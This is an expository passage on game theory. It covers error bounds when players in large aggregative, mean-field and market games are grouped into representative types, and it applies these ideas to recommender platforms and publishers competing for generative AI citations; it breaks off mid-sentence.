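Grouping players can lead an analyst to miss the equilibrium even when they know every payoff exactly. Players within a group may differ, which causes heterogeneity error, and the reduced game may treat a finite group as infinitely large, which causes finite-group error. Several papers bound these errors for games in which players affect one another only through averages or shares. The bounds show what makes the errors grow or shrink, but they rarely give a useful number for a particular game because they assume the worst case at almost every step.

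### One-shot games with a shared average

*Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Jacquot, Wan and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each player chooses a list of quantities, such as how much electricity to use in each hour. A player's cost depends on its own list and on the average of all N players' lists. The players may also share a limit, such as a cap on total demand in any hour.

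Their method starts by assuming that no player can affect the average, as in a continuum game. An equilibrium under this assumption is a Wardrop equilibrium, a concept from the study of road traffic. The method then merges similar players into groups and gives each group one set of possible actions and one cost function. Two numbers measure how badly these fit the members:

- δ is the largest gap between a member's possible actions and its group's. The gap between two sets is the farthest that any point in one of them lies from the other.
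- d is the largest gap between a member's marginal cost and its group's, at the same action and the same average. Marginal cost is how fast the cost rises as the player does slightly more.

Jacquot and colleagues compare each player's action in a Nash equilibrium of the full game with the action that the reduced game gives its group. Averaged over players, the distance between the two is at most

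L₂/(αN) + √(2R(3L₁δ/ρ + d)/α).

Here R is the size of the largest possible action, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast costs change with a player's own action and with the average. Some allowed profile must keep every player at least a distance ρ from the edges of its own options, and δ must be less than half of ρ. If there is a shared limit, the bound applies to equilibria in which the burden of the limit falls equally on all players.

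The remaining number, α, comes from a condition called strong monotonicity. For any two profiles, the change in each player's action times the change in its marginal cost, summed over all players, must be at least α times the sum of the squared changes in actions. Roughly, a player's marginal cost of doing something must rise as the player does more of it. A congestion game meets the condition if the cost of each resource rises with use at a steady or increasing rate and each player's utility curves downwards by at least a fixed amount.

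Without this condition, similar players may act very differently. This happens in Martin and Sandholm's production game, where a firm's profit is linear in its output. There α is zero, and no bound on the distance between similar firms' actions can be small.

The first term of the bound vanishes as the number of players, N, grows. The second term depends on how much players differ from their groups, so adding similar players doesn't change it. If the members of every group are identical, δ and d are both zero and only the first term remains.

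The bound can be larger than the actual error, as a small example shows. Each household in a very large population uses an amount x of electricity, between 0 and 1, and pays a price per unit equal to average use. It also loses (x − y)²/2, where y is the amount it would like to use. Its best choice is y minus the price. If half the households would like 1.01 and half would like 0.99, the price is 0.50, and they use 0.51 and 0.49. An analyst who merges them into one group with y = 1 predicts that every household uses 0.50. This prediction is off by 0.01 for each household but correct for the average.

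In this example α = 1, R = 1, δ = 0 and d = 0.01, so the second term of the bound is √0.02, or about 0.14. Much of the excess comes from a step in the proof that replaces the distance between two actions with its largest possible value, 2R. When all members of a group have the same possible actions, keeping the actual distance in that step gives a bound of d/α, which is 0.01 here.

The bound applies to the error in actions, and regret can be much smaller. A household that would like 1.01 but uses 0.50 could save only 0.00005 by using 0.51. More generally, without a shared limit, a player's regret is at most about L₁ times the error in its own action plus 2L₂ times the error in the average.

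That calculation assumes that the player can carry out its group's action, which may not be true. If the electric cars in a group need 15 kilowatt-hours on average, a car that needs 20 cannot follow the group's plan. The analyst can move each player to the nearest action it can take, which is at most δ away, but the adjusted actions may then break a shared limit.

### Charging 2,000 cars

Jacquot and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 electric cars over 24 hours. Each car needed between 1 and 30 kilowatt-hours and could charge only during its own stretch of hours. Owners preferred to charge as soon as they plugged in, but the price in each hour rose with total demand, and the rise became steeper at 500 units and again at 1,000. Total demand had to stay below 1,400 units in every hour.

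The researchers described each car by 74 numbers and used k-means to form between 5 and 100 groups. They could still solve the full game for comparison. This took 3 hours and 26 minutes, more than six times as long as solving the game with 100 groups. The predicted pattern of total demand differed from the true one by 2 to 5 per cent. Each doubling of the number of groups reduced the error by about 23 per cent.

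Jacquot and colleagues consider this close to a worst case, since they spread the cars' characteristics evenly instead of giving them natural clusters. But total demand is easier to predict than individual behaviour, because an overestimate for one car can cancel an underestimate for another. They did not report how much individual cars could save by leaving their group's plan.

K-means minimizes the average squared distance between players and the centre of their group, while the bound depends, through δ and d, on the worst-fitting player. Finding the grouping that minimizes the bound is computationally hard, so Jacquot and colleagues use k-means as a practical substitute. The k-means result also depends on the units, so energy will dominate the grouping if an analyst measures it in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours. It makes sense to scale each characteristic by how much it affects payoffs.

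Some cars can charge only at full power or not at all, which breaks the assumption that a player can choose anything between two possible actions. Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2022), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, prove that such games still have approximate equilibria in which no player randomises. If costs change in proportion to the average, every player's regret can be as low as a constant divided by the number of players.

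Their method first solves a game that allows in-between actions, then assigns real actions so that the average hardly changes. For example, if the solution has each of 1,000 cars charging at 30 per cent of full power, 300 cars charge at full power and 700 wait. If each car instead charged with probability 0.3, the number charging would typically differ from 300 by about 14. Assigning the actions avoids this error, but someone has to decide which 300 cars charge, so members of the same group no longer share a strategy.

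### Games played over time

In many games, today's choices affect tomorrow's options. A firm that uses more of its raw material today has less for tomorrow. A player's current position, such as the amount of raw material a firm has left, is called its state. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every state and period.

A mean-field game is a continuum game with such players. Each player's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the population distribution, which is the share of players who are in each state and take each action. Chance averages out over the population, so the distribution follows a predictable path. A strategy is an equilibrium if it is a best response to the path that results when everyone uses it.

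A mean-field game with several populations has one strategy and one distribution for each group. For example, sellers and buyers can have different rewards and different rules for how their states change, and these rewards and rules can depend on the distributions of all the groups. With K groups, the analyst has to find K strategies instead of one for each of the N players.

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, by Rama Cont and Anran Hu, bounds the average regret when each real player adopts its group's strategy. The argument goes through an intermediate game. This game has the same N players as the full game, but all members of a group have the same rewards and the same rules for changing state. The difference between the full game and the intermediate game is the heterogeneity error, and the difference between the intermediate game and the mean-field game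 is the finite-group error. The result is that

average regret in the full game ≤ ε + finite-group error + heterogeneity error,

where ε is the average regret of the strategies in the mean-field game, weighted by the size of each group. If the analyst solves the mean-field game exactly, ε is zero.

The heterogeneity error comes from using a group's reward function instead of each member's own. If this changes a member's reward by at most r in any period, it changes the total payoff from any strategy by at most 12r over twelve periods. As with payoffs estimated from data, the effect on regret can be twice as large, or 24r. Cont and Hu combine the values of r for all players by taking the square root of their average square. The result is smaller when members resemble their group more closely.

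The error from differences in how players' states change is harder to bound, because a player whose state changes differently also changes the situation other players face. In the paper's 2025 version, this part of the error bound sums the differences across all players instead of averaging them. If 1,000 players each differ from their group by 0.001, the total is 1, and the bound exceeds the largest possible regret in a three-period game.

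The finite-group error comes mainly from chance. If each of 100 members orders new stock with probability 0.3, the share who order is typically about 4.6 percentage points above or below 30 per cent. With 10,000 members, the typical gap is 0.46 points. As long as payoffs change smoothly with the shares, the error in payoffs shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. A player who changes strategy also shifts its own group's shares, but this effect is smaller and shrinks faster, in proportion to one over the group's size.

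When each group's influence is proportional to its size, the total finite-group error is at most a constant times √(K/N). It can be much larger if a small group has a lot of influence. If four wholesalers set the terms for a whole market, the random variation among those four matters no matter how many retailers there are.

Members of a group can start in different states without adding to the heterogeneity error. For example, a firm with a full warehouse and one with an empty warehouse can use the same strategy, because a strategy specifies what to do at each stock level. An analyst could also treat a player's fixed characteristics as part of its state and put everyone in one group. Cont and Hu point out that this reduces the heterogeneity error but increases the finite-group error, which grows with the number of states.

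### Two kinds of firm

Cont and Hu illustrate the bound with firms that make the same product from a raw material. In each period, a firm chooses how much to produce and how much material to order. It pays for production, orders and storage, plus extra for emergency supplies if it produces more than its stock allows. The product's price falls as the firms' average production rises.

Suppose the firms are identical except that a share α of them pay c₁ for each unit of material and the rest pay c₂. (This α is unrelated to the one in the monotonicity condition.) An analyst could use two groups, with no heterogeneity error, or one group with the average cost. With one group, the heterogeneity error is at most

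2 × periods × (largest order + largest output) × √(α(1 − α)) × |c₁ − c₂|.

The product of the last two factors is the standard deviation of the firms' costs. If orders and output can each be as high as 10, there are 12 periods, and equal numbers of firms pay 1.00 and 1.10, the bound is 24. This bound is very conservative because it assumes that in every period every firm orders the maximum and produces the maximum with an empty warehouse. For a firm that orders five units per period and never needs emergency supplies, the average cost is wrong by only 3 in total.

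Using two groups removes the heterogeneity error but increases the bound on the finite-group error. With many firms, this bound grows by a factor of √α + √(1 − α), which is about 1.41 for an even split and 1.26 for a split of 90 to 10. One group may therefore give the better bound when there are few firms and their costs are similar. As the number of firms grows, the finite-group error shrinks but the heterogeneity error from using one group stays the same, so two groups eventually give the better bound.

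Cont and Hu derive a threshold for the number of firms above which two groups always give a better bound than one. The threshold is proportional to 1/(α(1 − α)(c₁ − c₂)²). Halving the cost difference quadruples it, and changing the split from 50:50 to 90:10 multiplies it by 2.8. The formula includes a worst-case constant with no specific value, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether a market with 200 firms needs one group or two.

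The comparison also exaggerates the disadvantage of two groups. With 1,000 firms split evenly, random variation in each group's average output is about 1.41 times as large as it would be for a single group of 1,000. But the price depends only on the average output of all 1,000 firms, and the variation in the two groups partly cancels, so splitting the firms doesn't make the price less predictable. The bound increases because it adds the two groups' errors as if they never cancelled. In games like this, the actual disadvantages of extra groups are more computation and, if the analyst has to learn payoffs, less data for each group.

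This helps explain why Jacquot and colleagues found no comparable penalty. In their games, players choose definite quantities and respond only to the overall average, and the term for a finite number of players, L₂/(αN), does not depend on the number of groups. Jacquot and colleagues choose the number of groups by weighing accuracy against computing time.

### The best number of groups

When Cont and Hu's bound is a fair guide to the error, it implies a best number of groups. Suppose that players differ in one characteristic, spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as a cost. With K equal groups, each covers an interval of length 1/K, and the standard deviation within a group is 0.289/K. The total error is then roughly

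a√(K/N) + b/K,

where a and b depend on the game. With 1,000 players and a = b = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Groups | Finite-group error | Heterogeneity error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 16 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 64 | 0.253 | 0.016 | 0.269 |
| 256 | 0.506 | 0.004 | 0.510 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives K = (2b/a)^(2/3) × N^(1/3), or about 16 groups here. With a thousand times as many players (a million), the best number of groups is only ten times as large, about 159, and the total error falls to a tenth. The exact number of groups matters little, since using 8 or 32 instead of 16 raises the total error by only about 11 to 13 per cent.

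The first version of the paper gave the heterogeneity error as 1/(12K²), which is the variance within a group. The bound uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of that, so splitting one group into two cuts the error to a half, not a quarter. The first version still arrived at N^(1/3) because its simplified finite-group error also omitted a factor of √K, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

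The 2026 revision also covers compact state and action spaces, which include continuous quantities. When a player's state and action together have d ≥ 3 dimensions, a sample of players represents the population less accurately, and the finite-group error shrinks only as (K/N)^(1/d). The best number of groups then grows as N^(1/(d + 1)). With four dimensions, multiplying the number of players by a thousand multiplies the best number of groups by only about four.

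The calculation also changes if players differ in several ways. When five kinds of cost vary independently, halving the spread of all five within each group takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many groups. This may be one reason extra groups helped so slowly in the electric car example.

For a fixed number of groups, k-means looks for the grouping with the smallest heterogeneity error. Cont and Hu therefore recommend it for very large populations, but the analyst needs to know each player's characteristics to use it.

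For smaller populations, they formulate the choice of groups as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each player and each possible group, one variable is 1 if the player belongs to the group and 0 if not. The program minimizes the sum of the two error bounds. Groups can be left empty, so the solution determines the number of groups as well as their members.

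The finite-group part of the program sums the square roots of the group sizes. For 100 players, this is 10 with one group, 12.6 with groups of 90 and 10, and 14.1 with two groups of 50. The program therefore tends to separate a few unusual players rather than cut a large group in half, unless cutting it would reduce the heterogeneity error by much more. But the grouping depends on a and b, and using cautious constants for a will produce too few groups. It may be better to solve the game with several values of K and compare the regret of the lifted profiles in the full game.

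### One strategy for players who are nearly alike

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put all players in one group and bound the largest regret of any player. They build a mean-field game from any finite game whose players have the same states and actions. Given how many of the other players choose each action, they average a player's reward over all the ways to assign those actions to them. They then average these rewards over all players and fill in rewards for the proportions of actions that cannot occur with a finite number of players.

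Two numbers measure how far the original game is from this averaged version. One, again called α, is the largest difference in the probabilities of a player's next state, and the other, β, is the largest difference in a player's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are zero if the players are interchangeable. On the ring where players want to match their neighbours' colours, β is close to 1 even with a million players, because a player's reward depends on which two people chose its colour, and the averaging removes that information.

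If everyone uses the equilibrium strategy of the mean-field game for H periods, the regret of every player is at most a constant times

AH²/√N + αAH² + βH, where A = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1).

The first part is the finite-group error, and the other two are heterogeneity errors. L limits how much a small error in the population's shares can grow from one period to the next. Unlike Cont and Hu's 2025 bound, this one does not add up the differences of all players. It is no larger when a thousand players each differ slightly in how their states change than when only one does, as long as no player has much influence on the others.

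Yardim and He tested the approach on games whose players differed from one another. In a repeated game of rock, paper, scissors, each of the 2,000 players had its own rewards, and β was about 0.1. In an epidemic game, 1,000 players chose whether to isolate themselves. They differed in how easily they fell ill, how quickly they recovered and how much they disliked isolation, and α and β were both about 0.1. In both games, an algorithm that learned one shared strategy quickly reached low regret. A similar algorithm that learned a separate strategy for each player could in principle have found a better solution, but it struggled to converge and took more computing time.

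The bound is little help in the epidemic game, because with 20 periods αH² is 40, while a player's total reward cannot exceed 20. A third test simulated 1,000 taxis with different preferences for areas of a city. Training a shared strategy was again faster and ended with higher average rewards than training strategies that could take account of each taxi's identity. But high average rewards do not show that regret is low, since a single taxi might still do better by going elsewhere.

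### When small errors grow

The number A can greatly affect Yardim and He's bound in long games. Over 20 periods, A is about 5 if L is 0.8, exactly 20 if L is 1, and about 187 if L is 1.2. Over 50 periods with L at 1.2, A is about 45,000.

*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) studies when mean-field models are relevant to real applications and when they are practical to solve. Yardim and He say that the exponential growth with the length of the game is unavoidable in general, even when all players are identical.

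A game with two bars shows how this can happen. On the first evening, each of 10,000 identical people goes to bar A or bar B with equal probability. After that, if a share x went to A the evening before, each person goes to A with probability 2x − 0.5, or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Twelve evenings after the first, each person can stay in their bar or move to the other one. Because people dislike crowds, each person's payoff is the share of people who end up in the other bar, minus 0.1 if they moved.

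In the mean-field game, exactly half the people are in each bar every evening. Moving lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 and gains nothing, so everybody stays, and this is an equilibrium. With 10,000 people, the first evening's split typically differs from 50% by about 0.5 percentage points. This difference then roughly doubles every evening, and by the last evening everybody is almost always in the same bar. If they all stay, each gets 0. Any one of them could move alone and get about 0.9, so the lifted profile has a regret of about 0.9 on a scale where the largest possible payoff is about 1.

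With a million people, the same thing happens only three or four evenings later. Each extra evening of reasonable accuracy requires about four times as many people. More groups would not help either, because the people are all identical.

Mean-field models work better when random errors fade or at least do not multiply. In Cont and Hu's example, a firm's stock depends only on its own production and orders. Other firms affect its profit through the price, but a random change in their output does not directly change the firm's stock in the next period. The bound on the error in the distribution of stocks therefore grows only linearly with the number of periods.

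### A few players with large regret

Cont and Hu bound average regret, which can be small even when a few players could gain a lot by changing strategy. K-means can create groups in which this happens. Suppose that 500 firms have a cost of 1.0 per unit, 500 have a cost of 1.2, and one has a cost of 3. If the analyst asks for two groups, k-means puts the firms at 1.0 in one group and all the others in the second. This gives a total squared error of about 3.2, compared with 10 if the firm at 3 is left on its own and the other 1,000 are grouped together.

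Suppose also that the price is 4, no firm can affect it, and a firm that produces q units earns (4 − cost) × q − q²/2. A firm earns the most when q equals 4 − cost. The unusual firm's group has an average cost of about 1.204, so the group's strategy is to produce about 2.8 units. At that output, the unusual firm loses 1.11, whereas it could earn 0.50 by producing one unit. Its regret is 1.61, while the average regret across all 1,001 firms is 0.0016.

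Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. An error of 1.8 units by one small firm hardly changes a prediction of total output, but the result is poor advice for that unusual firm. If the unusual player is instead a dominant seller whose price others follow, its departure from the strategy could also change what everybody else should do.

Yardim and He's bound covers every player, but α and β are worst cases, so one unusual player can make them large and weaken the bound for everybody. An analyst who wants to know which players could have large regret can apply the argument behind the heterogeneity error to each player separately. If states change in the same way for all members of a group, a player's regret is at most the finite-group error plus twice the sum over all periods of the largest difference between its rewards and its group's. The analyst can then put players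 with large differences in their own groups. In a market of 1,001 small firms, a separate group for the firm with a cost of 3 would remove that firm's heterogeneity error and add almost nothing to the finite-group error.

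## How are providers and users grouped in markets and on platforms?

The creator game leaves out its 1,200 users because an analyst knows what each of them will watch before solving the game. Many models of real platforms make the same simplification. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect users mostly to pick their favourite of the items a platform recommends. Users sometimes try to steer the platform, for instance by playing a song they don't much like so that it offers more by the same artist, or by writing glowing reviews of a favourite. But they rarely work out what other users or providers will do. Providers, such as content creators and shops, have more to gain from predicting what others will do. A shop considers its rivals and how they might respond when it chooses its products and prices.

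A model can represent users as a distribution of demand and keep providers as players. Describing users in more detail then takes little extra computation, because each added type of user only adds a term to the sum that gives each provider's audience and doesn't change the number of profiles.

The simplification fails when users compete with one another. In *Computing Large Market Equilibria Using Abstractions*, Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2021) point out that a job site that only maximises clicks can send many applicants to some jobs and few to others. An applicant's chances then depend on where other people apply, so the model has to treat applicants as players too.

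### Tastes as points in a space

Boutilier and colleagues represent every user and every item as a point in a space of tastes. In their main example, the closer an item is to a user, the more the user likes it. Platforms estimate these positions from what users have clicked on, watched or bought. In the simplest version of the model, the platform knows every position exactly, each creator offers one item, and every user gets the closest item.

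The example has eight users and two creators, red and blue. A creator leaves the platform if it gets fewer than four users. Red's item is closest for five users and blue's for three. If all users get their favourite, blue leaves, and its three users can only get red's content afterwards. But one of red's five users likes both creators almost equally. If the platform sends that user to blue, both creators have four users and stay.

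An analyst who grouped users by favourite creator could miss this solution. The group of five would contain one nearly indifferent user and four who clearly prefer red, so its average member would clearly prefer red. Sending a fifth of the group to blue would then look worse than it is. Analysts should therefore group users by how strongly they prefer one item to another, as well as by which one they prefer.

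### One average user

Averaging can cause more serious errors than this. Suppose a platform has 200 users, 100 with a taste of 0 and 100 with a taste of 1. Each user watches the item closest to their taste, but only if it is within 0.3. Two creators each choose to make an item at 0, 0.5 or 1, and they split the audience if they choose the same position.

If an analyst replaces all 200 users with copies of the average user, whose taste is 0.5, only items at 0.5 attract viewers. Both creators choose 0.5 in this reduced game and expect 100 viewers each. In the full game, an item at 0.5 is too far from every user's taste to attract any viewers, so either creator would gain 100 by moving to an end. In the full game's pure equilibria, the creators serve opposite ends and have 100 viewers each, so the reduced game predicts the audience sizes correctly but not the strategies.

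The error comes from combining an average with a cut-off. Suppose instead that a single creator wants to minimise the average squared distance between its item and the users. For an item at position y, this is (0.5 − y)² + 0.25 with the actual users and (0.5 − y)² with copies of the average user. The two differ by 0.25 at every position, so using the average user still gives the right choice, 0.5. Averaging is harmless if it changes all of a provider's payoffs by the same amount, but cut-offs and competition between items usually prevent this.

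Dividing the users into two types removes the error. The game still has only nine profiles, because users are not players. When users vary more, having close tastes is not enough reason to group them. Users with tastes of 0.08 and 0.15 would both watch an item at 0 and nothing else, so merging them causes no error. A user with a taste of 0.22 is just as close to the one at 0.15, but would also watch an item at 0.5 if there were nothing at 0. Users are exactly interchangeable when they accept the same items and rank them in the same order.

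Clusters of users also do not show where providers will go. Boutilier and colleagues note that if a platform could place its creators anywhere, its problem would resemble choosing sites for facilities so that customers travel as little as possible. Solving that problem is also a standard way to cluster points. With two creators, 150 users with taste 0 and 50 with taste 1, the platform would place one creator at each taste. But the creator at 1 would have 50 viewers and could get 75 by joining the other at 0. In the only equilibrium, both creators serve taste 0 and the 50 users at 1 watch nothing.

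### A market with representative buyers

Kroer and colleagues apply grouping to Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up a fixed supply of items. These buyers respond to prices instead of to one another's strategies. The money can be artificial, as in a related method that some business schools use to allocate places on courses. On a content platform, the buyers could be creators and the items users' views. Prices would then spread attention more evenly among creators than a rule that only maximises clicks.

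Each buyer i has a budget B_i and a value for one unit of each item, and can buy fractions of a unit. A market equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation that meet two conditions: every buyer has the best bundle it can afford, and nothing is left over. Writing u_i for the total value of buyer i's bundle, one can find an equilibrium by choosing the allocation that maximises

B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂ + … + B_n log u_n

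without exceeding the supply of any item. An item's price is the rate at which extra supply of it would raise this sum. At these prices, all the items that a buyer purchases give it the same value per unit of money.

The calculation has one unknown for each pair of buyer and item. In Kroer and colleagues' largest data set, 69,897 people rated 8,228 films, which makes 575 million pairs. The method also needs a value for every pair, but the data contain only about 10 million ratings. The researchers therefore shrink the market.

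1. Fill in the missing values. Each buyer and each item gets a short list of numbers, and the estimated value is the sum of the products of matching entries. An algorithm adjusts the lists until the estimates fit the known values. This assumes that tastes follow a few common patterns, and it places buyers and items in a taste space like that of Boutilier and colleagues.
2. Use k-means to sort the buyers into groups, and do the same for the items. The centre of each group becomes a representative buyer or item.
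3. Give each representative buyer the total budget of its group, and each representative item the total supply of its group.
4. Solve the small market.
5. Lift the solution. Each original item gets the price of its representative, and the buyers in a group share what their representative bought.

Kroer and colleagues offer two ways to divide a group's goods among its members. In the proportional lift, each member gets a share of every good in proportion to its budget. In the recursive lift, the members trade the goods in a small market, using their individual values. A computer can solve these small markets in parallel, because solving each one requires information about only one group.

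A market with two buyers shows how the proportional and recursive lifts differ. Each buyer has a budget of 1, and there is one unit of tea and one of coffee. One buyer values the tea at 1.10 and the coffee at 1.00, and the other has the opposite values. Their representative has a budget of 2 and values each drink at 1.05, so it buys both at a price of 1 each. The proportional lift gives each buyer half of each drink, worth 1.05 in total, while the recursive lift gives each buyer all of their favourite drink, worth 1.10.

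The recursive lift gives every buyer at least as much value as the proportional lift. But it gives members of a group different bundles, so it is not a lifted profile in the strict sense. It can also increase envy, because if two people in one group each get all of their favourite item, someone in another group may now want what one of them has.

### How much a buyer can lose

Kroer and colleagues define a buyer's regret as the extra value it could get by spending its budget differently at the lifted prices. In the tea and coffee market, the proportional lift leaves each buyer with a regret of 0.05. Envy is the extra value a buyer would get from another buyer's bundle. In an exact equilibrium, regret is zero, and envy is also zero if all budgets are equal.

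When the supply of each item is scaled to one unit, a buyer's regret is at most the sum, over all items, of the absolute difference between the item's true value to the buyer and its value in the reduced market. If budgets are equal, the buyer's envy is also at most this sum. For each drink buyer, the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

The bound on regret holds because the buyer's bundle is the best it can afford at the reduced market's values, so another bundle can be better at the true values only because of errors in the reduced market's values. An item's error affects the comparison in proportion to the difference between the amounts in the two bundles, which is at most one unit. Each error therefore counts at most once, whereas errors in estimated game payoffs can count twice. The bound is also tight. Because the representative values both drinks equally, giving each buyer the wrong drink is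 also an equilibrium at the reduced market's values, and each buyer then has a regret of exactly 0.10.

In a large market, though, the bound can be too loose to use. With 7,200 buyers and equal budgets, an equal share is 1/7,200 of the whole supply. If each of a buyer's values is off by 1 per cent, the bound is 1 per cent of what the whole supply is worth to that buyer, or 72 times the value of an equal share. The actual loss is far smaller, at most about 2 per cent of the value of the best bundle the buyer can afford. This is because the buyer's bundle is at least as good as any other affordable one when judged by the approximate values, so its true value is at least 0.99/1.01 of the best alternative. The argument requires every value to have a small percentage error, which is unlikely when a group includes people who love an item and people who have no use for it.

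An allocation can also be wasteful even when every buyer's regret is low. Kroer and colleagues describe a market with two buyers and three items in which a tiny error in one value leads to an allocation where neither buyer has more than tiny regret. Yet a different allocation would give one buyer nearly half a unit more value without hurting the other. They also found no simple limit on how far the lifted prices can be from the true ones.

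### Jokes, household goods and films

The researchers tested the method on several sets of real valuations, mostly with equal, artificial budgets. One set came from 7,200 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. With 720 representative buyers, a simplified version of the ratings and the recursive lift, the allocation achieved almost 90 per cent of the total value in the full equilibrium. People got about 85 per cent of the value they could have bought at the lifted prices.

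Another test used a survey in which 2,876 people stated what they would pay for 50 household items, such as a toaster, a shovel and a rain jacket. The items were deliberately unrelated, so one person's values were harder to predict from another's. Accuracy fell faster here as the number of representatives decreased, and the recursive lift helped noticeably.

They also built a market of 1,500 people and 1,500 films. With 150 representatives on each side, which leaves a hundredth of the original pairs, the results were close to the full equilibrium. This test is weaker evidence than the other two because its values may be easier to compress than real tastes. Most of the ratings were missing, so the researchers generated the values with a model that described each person and film by 20 numbers plus an overall adjustment.

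The market with 69,897 people was too large for Kroer and colleagues to solve in full, so they reduced it to 4,000 representative buyers and 4,000 representative items. They then calculated regret for a sample of 1,000 people. Average regret was about 16 per cent with the proportional lift and 14 per cent with the recursive one, and the worst cases were not much higher. The researchers consider this relatively small, which seems fair for dividing up views or course places with artificial money, where the alternative may be a cruder rule. But a buyer spending real money would probably care about losing a seventh of the possible value.

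Real money causes another difficulty for the recursive lift, because each group's small market has its own prices and the same toaster could cost more in one group than in another. The researchers therefore used only the proportional lift for a version of the household market where people could keep unspent money.

### Prices do not make sellers strategic

Fisher markets have a fixed supply and no sellers who make decisions, and buyers take prices as given. A market equilibrium is therefore not a Nash equilibrium between sellers.

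Suppose buyers have $100 in total to spend on a product that two sellers offer. Each seller can supply up to 100 units at a cost of 40 cents each. If both supply all 100 units, the market price is 50 cents and each earns a profit of $10. But if one supplies only 60, the price rises to 62.5 cents and that seller's profit rises to $13.50. So although a price of 50 cents clears the market, a seller that understands its own influence on the price would supply less to raise it.

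A large buyer can also push prices up by buying more, or down by pretending not to want something. Kroer and colleagues measure regret at fixed prices, so their measure excludes gains from changing prices. These gains are small in a market with many small buyers because each buyer hardly affects prices, just as one player hardly matters in a continuum game. If there are a few large buyers or sellers, the analyst has to model them as players, even if everyone else is represented as demand.

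### Providers that compete for attention

Models of competition between content providers usually leave the providers ungrouped and simplify the users. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018), each provider has a list of items to choose from, and each user has a satisfaction level for every item. Users make no decisions. A provider's payoff is the expected number of users who see its item.

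If a platform shows each user the most satisfying item available, the providers may never settle on what to offer. Suppose two providers can each offer A, B or C to three users with the following satisfaction levels.

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Item B wins two of the three users against A, C wins two against B, and A wins two against C. As in rock, paper, scissors, one provider can always gain by switching items, so there is no pure equilibrium. Because the two providers are identical, there is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each provider chooses each item a third of the time.

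Replacing the users with three copies of the average user would hide the cycle. The average satisfaction is 0.4 for every item, so each provider would expect 1.5 users whatever the two providers offer. Every profile would therefore be an equilibrium of the reduced game, although in the full game every pure profile leaves at least one provider with a regret of 0.5 or 1.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz restore a pure equilibrium by changing how the platform chooses what to show. For each user, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose satisfaction level is at least that high. If there are none, it shows nothing. When one provider offers A and the other B, each now expects to reach one user. Switching to the rival's item would lower this to 0.6, and switching to C would leave it at 1, so neither provider gains by switching. However, a user sees nothing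 a third of the time.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule that always shows something can both guarantee a pure equilibrium and meet their fairness conditions, one of which requires a user's favourite item to be more likely to be shown than any other. Their own rule guarantees a pure equilibrium because it creates a potential game, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever provider switches. Each profitable switch raises this function, so providers must eventually run out of profitable switches.

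Later models give providers more freedom in choosing content. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) describes 2022 work by Hron and others, and separately by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, that places content in a space with many dimensions to study when a Nash equilibrium exists and whether providers specialise or aim for broad appeal. A model with one average user could not show whether providers specialise, because there would be only one taste to serve. *Content Prompting* adds that if providers care only about how many users they get, there may be a continuum of equally good equilibria.

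Prasad and colleagues' model has 5 or 10 providers, who differ in skill, and 50 or 100 users, each of whom can stand for a whole type of user. In the tests with film ratings, they use k-means to sort films into 10 or 20 kinds of content, which groups the providers' possible actions but not the providers themselves.

Their providers choose the content they believe will do best, without anticipating how rivals will react. A stable outcome may therefore be far from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a provider's current content earns 8 and another kind would earn 10, but the provider believes the other kind would earn only 5. The provider does not switch and never discovers the mistake, so its regret is 2.

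The platform can help by prompting a provider to try something new and promising it an audience if it does. In simulations with 20 kinds of content, such prompts raised users' total benefit in the final period by an average of 9.3 per cent in invented markets and 3.7 per cent in markets based on film ratings. But computing the best prompts is slow. With 50 kinds of content, 10 providers, 100 users and only five periods, a leading commercial solver found no workable plan in 12 hours. Grouping similar providers might help with problems of this size, but the groups would also have to account for providers' skills and beliefs.

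### Creators and generative AI

Generative AI competes with creators for attention and gives them new decisions to make. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies publishers who want an AI search tool to cite them. It represents the users as a single question. Each publisher chooses where to place its document in a space of meanings, with a penalty for moving away from its original text. The tool's answer is roughly an average of the documents closest to the question, sometimes mixed with the tool's own knowledge.

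In simulations, five publishers took turns improving their documents. They almost never settled when the tool cited only the document closest to its answer. They always settled when the tool used all the documents and the chance of a citation fell linearly with a document's squared distance from the answer, because this creates a potential game.

Dekel and colleagues do not group their five publishers, and there is little need to with so few. But grouping would suit their stable version, because a publisher's payoff there depends on the others only through their average position and how spread out they are. Publishers with similar original texts and costs are therefore close to interchangeable. If the tool instead uses only the few closest documents, a small move can bring a document into the answer or drop it, which changes payoffs abruptly.

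In Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, creators choose both how good to make their content and how much of it to share with the platform's AI. Each creator has its own costs, and a single formula for total traffic replaces the users. Creators and the AI divide this traffic in proportion to quality, and the AI's quality depends on how much good content it receives. The platform returns a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to creators who share. With the qualities fixed, a creator gains from sharing if ρ is greater than

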